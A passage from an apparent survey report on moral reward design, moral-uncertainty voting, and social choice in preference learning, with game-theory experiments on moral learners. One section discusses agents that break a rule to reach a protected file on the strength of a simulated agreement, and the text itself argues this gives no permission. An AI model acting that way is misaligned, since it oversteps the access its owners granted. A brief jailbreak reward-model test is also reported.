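Other results suggest that neither model fully learned its formula. In the game just described, the self-interested model always cooperated when moving first, although its stated beliefs made cooperating worth 27.5 and defecting about 50. The moral model also played the responder in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. When the split was 85 to 15 and refusing left both players with 10, the model accepted only 2% of the time, although *Homo moralis* has no reason to give up 15 for 10.

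The models also set prices as two competing sellers. The moral model set the lowest prices, which does not follow from the formula. If both sellers charge the same price, each earns most at the monopoly price, so *homo moralis* has a reason to charge more than an ordinary competitor. The model may have learned a looser idea of fairness, which would suit customers better because the formula counts only the seller's own payoff.

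### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain how people choose among gambles. The theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Losses matter more than gains of the same size, and people give too much weight to small chances of extreme outcomes. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25x^0.88. Winning $100 therefore has a value of about 58 and losing $100 a value of about −129, so a typical person refuses to bet $100 on a fair coin.

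Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built part of this theory into a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. It needs only a label of good or bad for each response, whereas the common alternative DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from pairs of responses. The method has three steps:

1. Compute r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give the response than a fixed reference copy of the model.
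2. Estimate the average of r over the model's possible responses. This is the reference point, z₀.
3. Give a good response the value σ(b(r − z₀)) and a bad one σ(b(z₀ − r)), and adjust the model to raise these values.

Here σ is the logistic function and b sets how quickly the curve flattens. With b = 0.1, raising a good response from the reference point to 10 above it increases its value by 0.23, while raising it from 40 to 50 above adds only 0.01.

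| Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|
| Reference point | Kept |
| Diminishing sensitivity | Kept, with a logistic curve instead of the power 0.88 |
| Losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains | Absent by default, since good and bad examples have equal weight |
| Distorted probabilities | Left out |

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that giving the bad examples more weight may work better for preventing toxic output.

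In one comparison, KTO scored 53.5% on a set of mathematics problems and DPO 40.0%. Replacing the curve with a straight line lowered KTO's score to 42.0%, and its score on a broader reasoning test from 52.6% to 6.1%. The curve may help for a statistical reason, since its flat ends make training ignore responses far from the reference point, including some with the wrong label. Developers have continued to use the method. *MR-Align* (2025), for instance, uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

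In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) brought back the distorted probabilities, assuming that people misjudge the probability of text as they misjudge the probability of winning money. With suitable stored data, their method matched training that constantly generates new responses. It also allowed less frequent sampling in mathematics, where a program, not a person, checks the answers, so it is doubtful that the benefit comes from matching human perception.

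KTO's curve applies to changes in the probability of text, not to people's gains or losses. A model trained with KTO therefore doesn't acquire a human attitude to loss, and any moral content has to come from the labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the curve that describes how people value money almost certainly doesn't describe how they judge text.

### Universalisation and bargaining

People often object to an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, modelled this with the formula

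probability of judging the act acceptable = σ(τ(U(n) − U(0)) − b)

Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U is the total welfare when that many people act. The constant τ sets how strongly welfare affects the judgment, and b is a general bias toward finding acts unacceptable.

In the main experiment, participants judged a story in which 20 people fish in a lake and a more powerful hook becomes available. The fish survive if fewer than three people use it and die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so he will do no harm. When nobody else wanted the hook, 76% of participants found John's choice acceptable, compared with only 44% when everyone else wanted it but held back. An empathy-based reward would treat the two cases alike, because John's choice has the same consequences in both.

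In another version, John runs a tour boat and would profit from a new motor oil however many fishermen used it, but widespread use would kill the fish. *Homo moralis* in John's position would use the oil. Participants were still less accepting when the fishermen also wanted to use it (42%) than when they did not (71%). Their judgments accounted for everyone's welfare, which seems a better basis for a reward than the actor's own payoff. But a designer would then have to tell the agent how many people would like to act, because the agent cannot see this from their behaviour.

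Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat universalisation as one of several shortcuts to the agreement that the people affected would reach if they could negotiate. Others are following a familiar rule and "virtual bargaining", which means simulating the negotiation. The agent should choose the method m that maximises the expected value of

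Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C(m)

where Δu is each person's gain compared with having no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. Suppose a rule yields a product of 3.5 at a cost of 0.1, and virtual bargaining yields 4 at a cost of 1. The rule is better, by 3.4 to 3. If the stakes make both products ten times larger, bargaining wins by 39 to 34.9.

The researchers tested the idea by prompting language models and did not train a reward. Half of the 240 main test cases were easy. In the other half, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, as when an agent needs a protected file and cannot reach the colleague who owns it. Models told to follow rules did poorly on the hard cases, while models told to simulate bargaining were almost perfect but wrote the most text. Models told to first choose a method came in between. The researchers set the correct answers by working out what a virtual bargain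 would produce, so the high accuracy shows that models can follow the method, but not that its answers are right.

The colleague in that example has not agreed to anything. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", and *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* applies this remark to virtual bargaining. A simulated agreement may be good evidence of what the colleague wants, but it does not give the agent permission.

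### Description and standard

The main objection to all these rewards is Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". People may judge badly, and a formula that fits their judgments well will reproduce their mistakes.

An agent that works with people has to predict what they will accept, which is a good reason to include psychology in its model of the world. But this does not show that the agent's reward should copy people's preferences.

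Another reply is that if guilt makes agents clean the river, it may not matter whether people really feel guilt in that form. But if results are the standard, the designer should choose the weights that produce the best ones, as Hughes and colleagues did. They got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05, whereas the human estimates put guilt above envy.

Moral philosophers also rely on people's judgments. In reflective equilibrium, they adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, takes this as a reason to expect that moral theories will help to describe ordinary judgment. A designer could argue in the other direction, that ordinary judgments are evidence about morality. This argument has some force, but fitting a formula to survey answers leaves out the step in which people can give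 up an intuition after thinking about it.

Levine and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reply. They take contractualism as the standard and use psychology only to find ways of approximating it that take less time and effort. A designer can then call a human habit a mistake if it leads away from the agreement people would reach. The argument still needs a defence of contractualism, and Levine and colleagues invite readers who prefer another ideal, such as utilitarianism, to approximate that instead.

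A designer who has a separate standard can use it to check which parts of each model merely copy a bias. Envy is the clearest example. An agent with the human estimate of α = 0.16 and no other social concern values an outcome of 2 for itself and 10 for someone else at 2 − 0.16 × 8 = 0.72. It therefore prefers an outcome of 1 for each, which leaves both worse off. In one of Hughes and colleagues' games, envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples and gained nothing by it.

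Loss aversion would be a bias in an agent that chooses medical treatments, because its choice could change with the reference point even if the patients' prospects stayed the same. The default form of KTO leaves out loss aversion. Concern about purity, which moral foundations theory traces partly to the need to avoid disease, may also bias people towards condemning harmless acts.

For social value orientation and *homo moralis*, the bias would come from copying the average person's selfishness. A moral weight of 0.10 produces defection in the prisoner's dilemma unless something else is added, and researchers training GPT-4o used 0.5 instead. Universalisation has a different problem. In one of the fishing studies, only 27% of participants changed their judgment with the number of people interested, while 55% always accepted John's choice and 18% always rejected it. Most participants did not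 use universalisation, so a designer who favours it has to defend it on its merits.

Bargaining models can copy existing inequalities of power. Suppose two people divide 10 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The product of their gains is highest when each gets 5. If one of them would get 4 without an agreement, the best division gives that person 7 and the other 3. Le Pargneux describes a similar feature in the work of the economist Ken Binmore, for whom fairness norms reflect "the historical accidents frozen into the power structure". A designer could measure gains from a fairer starting point, but cannot use psychology to determine which starting point is fair.

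## Combining rival theories and disagreeing people

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right still has to give the agent one policy. Philosophers call this problem moral uncertainty. A designer who asks a thousand people and gets conflicting answers faces a similar problem. Researchers have taken methods for both from voting theory.

### Expected choice-worthiness

One method copies the usual way of handling uncertainty about facts. The designer gives each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so that the credences add up to 1. Each theory assigns every option a choice-worthiness, a number for how good the option is according to that theory. The agent picks the option a with the highest expected choice-worthiness,

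C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + … + CₙWₙ(a)

where C is a theory's credence and W its choice-worthiness. This sum can serve as an ordinary reward, so any standard algorithm can maximise it.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, use small grid worlds based on the trolley problem to show what can go wrong. In the "double trolley" version, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people (five in this example). The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop it, switch it to a track with two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed. The deontological score counts only harm the agent causes, and treats pushing as worse than switching.

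| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Expected score at equal credence | −2.5 | **−1.5** | −2.5 |
| The same, with deontological scores multiplied by ten | −20.5 | −6 | **−2.5** |

Multiplying the deontological scores by ten doesn't change the theory. The ranking stays the same, and the gap between doing nothing and pushing is still four times the gap between doing nothing and switching. But the agent now chooses to do nothing, so its choice depends on a scale that the designer picked arbitrarily.

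Some theories share a scale. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether fish can suffer can agree on how much a human headache matters. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend expected choice-worthiness in such cases, but doubt that every pair of theories has a common unit. They compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which favours the worse off. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. The utilitarian benefit is 9 at any age. The prioritarian benefit is √25 − √16 = 1 for someone who would otherwise die at 16, but only about 0.54 for someone who would otherwise die at 64. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second, and neither theory gives a reason to prefer one exchange rate.

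### Variance voting

If there is no common scale, the designer can try to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence alone. Variance voting does this by dividing each theory's scores by their spread. The agent picks the action with the highest total of

Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

over all theories i. Here Qᵢ(a) is the choice-worthiness theory i expects from action a and everything that follows, μᵢ is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ is the standard deviation.

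Suppose the double trolley is the only decision the agent will ever make. The utilitarian scores have a mean of −2.67 and the deontological scores a mean of −1.67, and both have a standard deviation of 1.70.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian vote | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total at equal credence | −0.20 | **0.39** | −0.20 |

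The agent switches when its credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75. Above 0.75 it pushes the man, and below 0.25 it does nothing. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the votes stay the same.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the gap between each theory's best and worst options instead. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to theories that sort all actions into two classes. In their example, Sophie has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and a 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. Equalising the gaps treats a lie under the ban as being as bad as that outcome is under utilitarianism, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. Variance voting reduces the problem because a theory with nearly all its options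 at the two extremes has a large standard deviation. MacAskill and colleagues also give a geometric argument for variance voting. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory's scores are from such an equal rating.

The worked example leaves out how much is at stake. In the classic trolley problem, the agent can only switch, harming one person, or do nothing, harming X people. With two options, each theory's votes are 1 and −1, so the theory with more credence wins whether X is 2 or 10. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging the variance over all the states the agent encounters. Each theory's votes are then larger when more than usual is at stake under that theory. They drew X uniformly between 1 and 10. If each episode is a single decision, switching then requires at least 84% credence in utilitarianism for X = 2, 57%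 for X = 5 and 37% for X = 10.

But averaging also makes the agent's ethics depend on which cases it encounters. If X ranged up to 100, saving five people would look unimportant by comparison, and the agent would need a credence of 93% to switch when X = 5. Adding a few disasters to the simulator may therefore change how the agent handles minor accidents.

The result also depends on how the designer lists the options. If the agent in the double trolley can push the man with either hand, and the designer counts this as two options, the range in which switching wins moves to roughly 0.23 to 0.73. MacAskill and colleagues would give each option a size so that splitting one in two doesn't affect the result, but someone then has to decide on the sizes.

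Learning the votes with standard Q-learning would make the estimates of each theory's Q too optimistic, because it would assume that the theory controlled every later action. Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm, Variance-SARSA, instead bases the estimates on the actions the compromise policy will take. In their experiments, the trained agent chose the switch in the double trolley when the credences were fairly close, and did so more readily as X rose.

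### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Nash voting, has the theories compete by voting. Each theory gets its own learning program, and each program gets the same budget of votes for the episode. At every step, a program can use some of its budget to vote for or against each action. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to vote in the way that best serves its theory, so nobody has to compare the theories' scales of value.

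The method has two flaws, which a simple example explains. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and its program uses its whole voting budget of 1 to support pushing the man. Pushing then has 0.6 weighted votes. The deontological program has only 0.4 to use, so whether it votes against pushing or for another action, pushing stays at least 0.2 ahead. The agent therefore never chooses the compromise of switching, even though both theories rate it well above their worst option. The number of people on the track also makes no difference, because both programs always use their whole budgets.

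Two changes to the experiment helped somewhat. When each episode contained two trolley problems but only one budget of votes, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second problem in case it put more lives at stake. The agent also sometimes compromised when each program was unsure during training which theory it faced. But the training was often unstable, and each of Ecoffet and Lehman's plots comes from a single training run.

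### An option that no theory favours

Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate a different weakness of variance voting by adding a "doomsday" action to the classic trolley problem. The action scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Both theories rank it last, and the agent never takes it.

Merely having the doomsday action available changes what the agent does. With five people on the track and no other decisions, the agent normally switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. With the doomsday action available, the threshold is about 0.89. The utilitarian standard deviation rises from 2 to 140, while the deontological one rises only from 0.5 to 4.5. Most of the utilitarian vote goes to opposing doomsday, leaving little for the choice between one death and five. Deleting any option that every theory ranks last would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious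 way to extend that to harder cases. Adding the doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some such defect is unavoidable. With three or more options, a voting rule that does not rely on chance cannot meet all of these conditions:

- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the rule does not choose B. This is the Pareto condition.
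- Adding another option does not make the rule switch from A to B. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition but fails independence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence but fails the Pareto condition, though they have no proof. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but Amartya Sen later extended it to numerical scores without a common scale, so rescaling the scores differently would not avoid the problem.

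The agent could pick one of the rival theories at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and follow it. But if a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours permanently shutting down the internet, an agent that draws a theory at each of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of doing so.

### A parliament of theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain before they vote. They believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk that a lottery would pick a terrible one. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can assume they never discover this, as real politicians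 soon would.

Newberry and Ord's example is Kira, who is choosing dinner.

| Moral view | Credence | Permitted dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts too | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

Kira would choose the pork pie if she followed the most likely view, and the linguine if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, which has a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. This is a plausible guess about the bargaining, but they do not calculate the outcome.

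A parliament can also choose compromises that would never maximize a weighted sum. Suppose two theories score option A at 10 and 1, option B at 1 and 10, and option C at 5 and 5. C never has the highest expected choice-worthiness, whatever the credences or exchange rate, but delegates who strongly want to avoid a score of 1 might agree on it. Defenders of the sum can reply that C is worse for both theories than a coin toss between A and B, which gives each an expected score of 5.5.

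Newberry and Ord's other main argument for a parliament is that it limits fanaticism. Under expected choice-worthiness, a tiny credence in the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate every decision. In a parliament of 100, a view with a credence of 1% has one delegate, however high the stakes would be if it were true.

The parliament's votes can be inconsistent. If three equally likely theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No reward can represent these votes, just as none can represent the circular ranking of populations. Newberry and Ord note that the circle disappears if the parliament settles every decision of a lifetime in a single session, but nobody could work out the result.

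Recent systems use parts of this idea. *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* (Clatterbuck, 2025) describes software in which delegates with different worldviews divide a budget, for example between medicines for people in immediate danger and air filters that prevent later illness. The software advises donors and does not train an agent. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two language agents negotiate over several rounds. One follows an ethical framework, such as care ethics or libertarianism, and the other has no framework or a deliberate bias. This setup can show how a principled negotiator fares against an unprincipled one, but a parliament needs every delegate to represent a moral view. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets stakeholders rank theories by priority, with ties allowed, which avoids numerical credences.

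Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that credences should also depend on the situation in *Accounting for Context*. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either a hospital patient or a stock of insulin. The robot's hurried forecast of the blockade's length is unreliable, so they reduce the weight of the utilitarian score for saving the insulin to a tenth, but leave the weight for saving the patient unchanged. They prove that the robot may then choose an option that every theory ranks lower.

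Suppose the credences are equal, the utilitarian scores are 10 for the insulin and 8 for the patient, and the deontological scores are 2 and 1. The insulin scores higher under both theories, but after the adjustment, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the patient wins by 4.5 to 2.7. Szabo and Modgil do not consider this a serious defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. But subtracting 8 from both utilitarian scores, which leaves the theory unchanged, makes the insulin win by 2 to 0.5. Because a bad forecast is a problem with the facts, it seems safer to correct the forecast than to lower the credence in utilitarianism.

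### How preference learning counts votes

Disagreement between people raises the same problems, and language model developers face it whenever they pool ratings. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, the standard Bradley–Terry method ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer a response to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

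Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three responses A-B-C, and the other 40 rank them B-C-A.

| Response | Beats | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 60% of the time, C 60% | 60% |
| B | A 40%, C 100% | **70%** |
| C | A 40%, B 0% | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. If the developers had never sampled C, which every rater ranks below B, A would have won. In this form of the doomsday problem, weak responses in the training data can determine which good response wins. The raters also have a reason to lie. If the 60 pretend to rank C above B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

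Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are richer and lose 1 unit of welfare from the distraction, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average welfare by 1.2 units, but 80% of users would vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average welfare from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

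*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible damage as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility in the worst case. The paper assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more, so comparisons carry some information about strength of preference. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a head-to-head vote, achieves a ratio of about β/2, where β measures how consistent the choices are. No method can do better in the worst case. For RLHF and DPO the ratio is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially or without limit if training must keep the model close to its original version.

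### Unanimous preferences

Borda counting respects a preference that every rater shares, but real reward models may not, because they can't assign scores freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which add up a response's features with fixed weights. It proves that with these rewards, Bradley–Terry training and a wide range of similar methods can rank B above A even if every rater prefers A. Bradley–Terry training can also miss a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair.

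Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why a trained reward model can get a comparison wrong even when every rater agrees on it. When raters disagree on other comparisons, large weights increase the training loss because they make the model confidently wrong about somebody. Training then uses its limited weight to fit the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences, and may get a unanimous comparison wrong if the difference is small. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters, so this failure could give a response more reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic. They proved that the failure remains possible with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks.

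These theorems say that failures can occur, not how often they do. There are also repairs:

- Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects unanimity and, where possible, majorities. It fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the response with the most majority wins that a linear reward can place there without overruling a unanimous preference.
- Hollender and Kraiczy showed that linear rewards respect unanimity, under further assumptions, if the training comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and have equal lengths. Majority rankings can still fail.
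- *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates both conditions less often than linear Bradley–Terry training on synthetic and real preferences, but making it efficient for many responses is still an open problem.

### Protecting minorities

Respecting unanimity doesn't help the students who need the grant, because their interests conflict with other people's. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies maximin to groups of raters. It learns a separate reward for each group, then trains one model to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Like maximin for individuals, it can allow large losses for most people for the sake of a small gain to the worst-off group.

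Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare is less drastic. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen minimum. They prove that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Setting the minimum at the highest level that everyone can reach gives maximin.

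They tested the method on choices between language model responses by 2,387 people, whose preferences they modelled with 15 features. Under the utilitarian optimum and under ordinary RLHF, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between responses at random. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit, but raising them lowered average welfare, and protecting a few people accounted for most of the drop. In data on kidney allocation and food donations, people differed mainly in how strongly they held their preferences. The choice of rule matters more in the trolley and language model data, where people wanted opposite things.

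Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that a model trained on pooled ratings has the same average effect on people as one that answers each question as a randomly drawn rater would. This holds if the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training and chooses between answers with the probabilities its reward implies. A system that always takes the highest-scoring response follows the Borda ranking instead, whereas one that chooses randomly in this way sometimes mentions the grant.

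Siththaranjan and colleagues represent disagreement with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. A cautious developer can train on the score at the bottom 1% of that range. The researchers tested this using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The ratings came from people who had judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the model had no information about which.

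| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from the caution, since using the average made jailbreaks more successful. Caution helped here because the answers that drew strong objections were harmful. The same rule could suppress accurate information about contraception if a small group of raters strongly disliked it.

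### The remaining moral choices

A designer has to decide whether the weights represent how likely each theory is to be true or how many people support it. Szabo and Modgil treat credences as the shares of people who support each theory, but a theory that 30% of people accept is not necessarily 30% likely to be true. A good argument against a theory should immediately lower a thoughtful person's credence in it, but its supporters still have a claim to be heard until they change their minds. An agent acting for one uncertain person may therefore need different weights from an agent acting for a divided public, even if they use the same formula.

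Arrow's theorem shows that the designer must give up at least one of its conditions, but it doesn't determine which. Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives may be tolerable if the agent has a short, fixed list of actions, but dangerous if other people can add options. Measuring harm also requires choosing a baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues mostly use a random choice between responses, but a student could reasonably compare the chatbot with a good human adviser, and by that standard the chatbot might harm many more people.

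Combining people's views also requires deciding whose views to include. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training objective as an implicit voting rule, so a developer who pools ratings has already chosen a voting rule, and the voters are the people hired to rate. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that openly setting weights and floors concentrates power in whoever sets them, and they leave the choice of who that should be to governance. Some developers have widened the electorate by asking members of the public to help draft a model's constitution, but animals and future people still depend on others to vote on their behalf.

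## Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, from simple learners to language models

After choosing a moral reward, a designer trains an agent on it and checks whether the agent acts as the theory recommends. A series of three studies has done this with nearly the same rewards, starting with very simple learners and ending with a language model. In 2023, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi compared six kinds of agent in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

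| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Own points |
| Utilitarian | Own points plus the other player's points |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the two players' points ÷ their sum) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | Half the equality reward plus half the kindness reward, with kindness scaled down to 1 |

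The equality, kindness and mixed rewards represent virtue ethics. The researchers included the mixed agent because they think a virtuous character combines several virtues. But all three rewards are for single moves, and the kindness reward is hard to tell apart from a rule to always cooperate.

### Six agents in three games

A selfish player may defect out of greed, to gain at a cooperator's expense, or out of fear of being the only one to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma gives a player both reasons. In the volunteer's dilemma, also called chicken, somebody has to do an unpleasant job and both players do worst if neither volunteers, so greed is the only reason to defect. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can settle for catching a hare alone, so the only reason to defect is fear. The 2023 payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma differ slightly from those used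 so far.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, choosing each move based on what both players did in the previous round, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The table below shows how often each result occurred at the end of training. "Cooperative agents" are the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents, which behaved almost identically.

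| Pair and result | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents: both cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selfish and cooperative: both cooperate | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |
| Selfish and cooperative: selfish agent exploits the other | 100% | 56–57% | up to 43% |
| Two equality agents: both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |

The equality agents defected so often because their reward is the same for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, matching the other player's move always earns 1, and a mismatch earns 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Equality agents also exploited cooperative opponents in 15–20% of runs of that game. They had not finished learning, since in longer runs they slowly learned to cooperate. Within 10,000 rounds, however, the equality reward produced less equal results than any other moral reward.

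These games can't show much about how the four cooperative agents differ. In all three, cooperating raises the total payoff by 1 to 5 points, whatever the other player does. A utilitarian agent therefore has the same best move as an agent rewarded for kindness, and the deontological agent is never penalized for cooperating. Tennant and colleagues found that the deontological, kindness and mixed agents achieved total payoffs as high as the utilitarian agent's.

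The selfish agent exploited the deontological agent's cooperation in every run. This needs a separate explanation, because the deontological agent's norm allows it to defect against a player who has just defected. After the other player defects, its reward is 0 for either move. The program also starts all its estimates of future reward at 0, so the estimates for the two moves stay tied. The agent most likely cooperated only because the program happened to break ties in favour of cooperation. If so, its failure to defend itself is weak evidence about deontology.

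### Populations that choose their partners

Real agents will meet others with different values and can often choose whom to deal with. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied populations of 16 agents. In every episode, each agent looked at what the others had done last, picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used in the rest of this report. The study dropped the mixed agent and added four antisocial agents with reversed rewards, such as an anti-utilitarian that minimises the total payoff and an aggressive agent rewarded for every defection, which made nine types in all. There were nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one of each other type, and each trained for 30,000 episodes.

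Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, where the majority was utilitarian or kind. With a deontological majority it settled at about 60%, even though the deontological agents themselves cooperated nearly all the time, because of the partners they chose. A deontological agent loses reward only for defecting against a past cooperator, so it can avoid all risk of a penalty by never choosing one as a partner. The deontological agents learned to pick the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which then exploited them. As a result, the deontological agents earned high moral reward but the fewest points of any type.

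This resembles norm avoidance, in that the agents arranged for their norm not to apply. But they then cooperated anyway, so they didn't break the spirit of the norm at anyone else's expense. The damage to others was indirect, because the antisocial agents did especially well in this population. The designers wrote the norm for playing the game, but the agents also used it to choose partners. A designer could add a separate reward for choosing partners who cooperate.

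Selfish agents mostly kept defecting in every population except the one with an equality majority, where they cooperated around 40% of the time. The equality agents there cooperated at about the same rate, so they were far from the most cooperative partners. With a utilitarian majority, the selfish agent's cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training, presumably because exploiting partners who always cooperate carries no penalty. These agents could not talk to each other. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues have since proposed training a single cooperative language model as a "seed" whose behaviour spreads to untrained models through discussion and negotiation.

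### The same rewards in a language model

For their 2025 study, Tennant and colleagues moved the rewards into Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. Unlike the version of GPT-4o that imitated worked answers based on *homo moralis*, Gemma received the rewards directly. The main types of training used four:

- the model's own points
- the sum of both players' points
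- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round
- the model's own points minus that penalty

As before, the two players' combined points are always 2 higher when the model cooperates. With the penalty alone, defecting is penalised by 3 after the opponent has cooperated but not after the opponent has defected, so the model has no reason to prefer either move in the second case. Adding the model's own points to the penalty gives it a preference in both cases.

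| Opponent's last move | Model's move | Reward if opponent now cooperates | Reward if opponent now defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperated | Defect | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Defected | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defected | Defect | 4 | 1 |

Cooperating is better by 2 if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and defecting is better by 1 if the opponent defected. The best policy, counting only the current round, is therefore tit-for-tat. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

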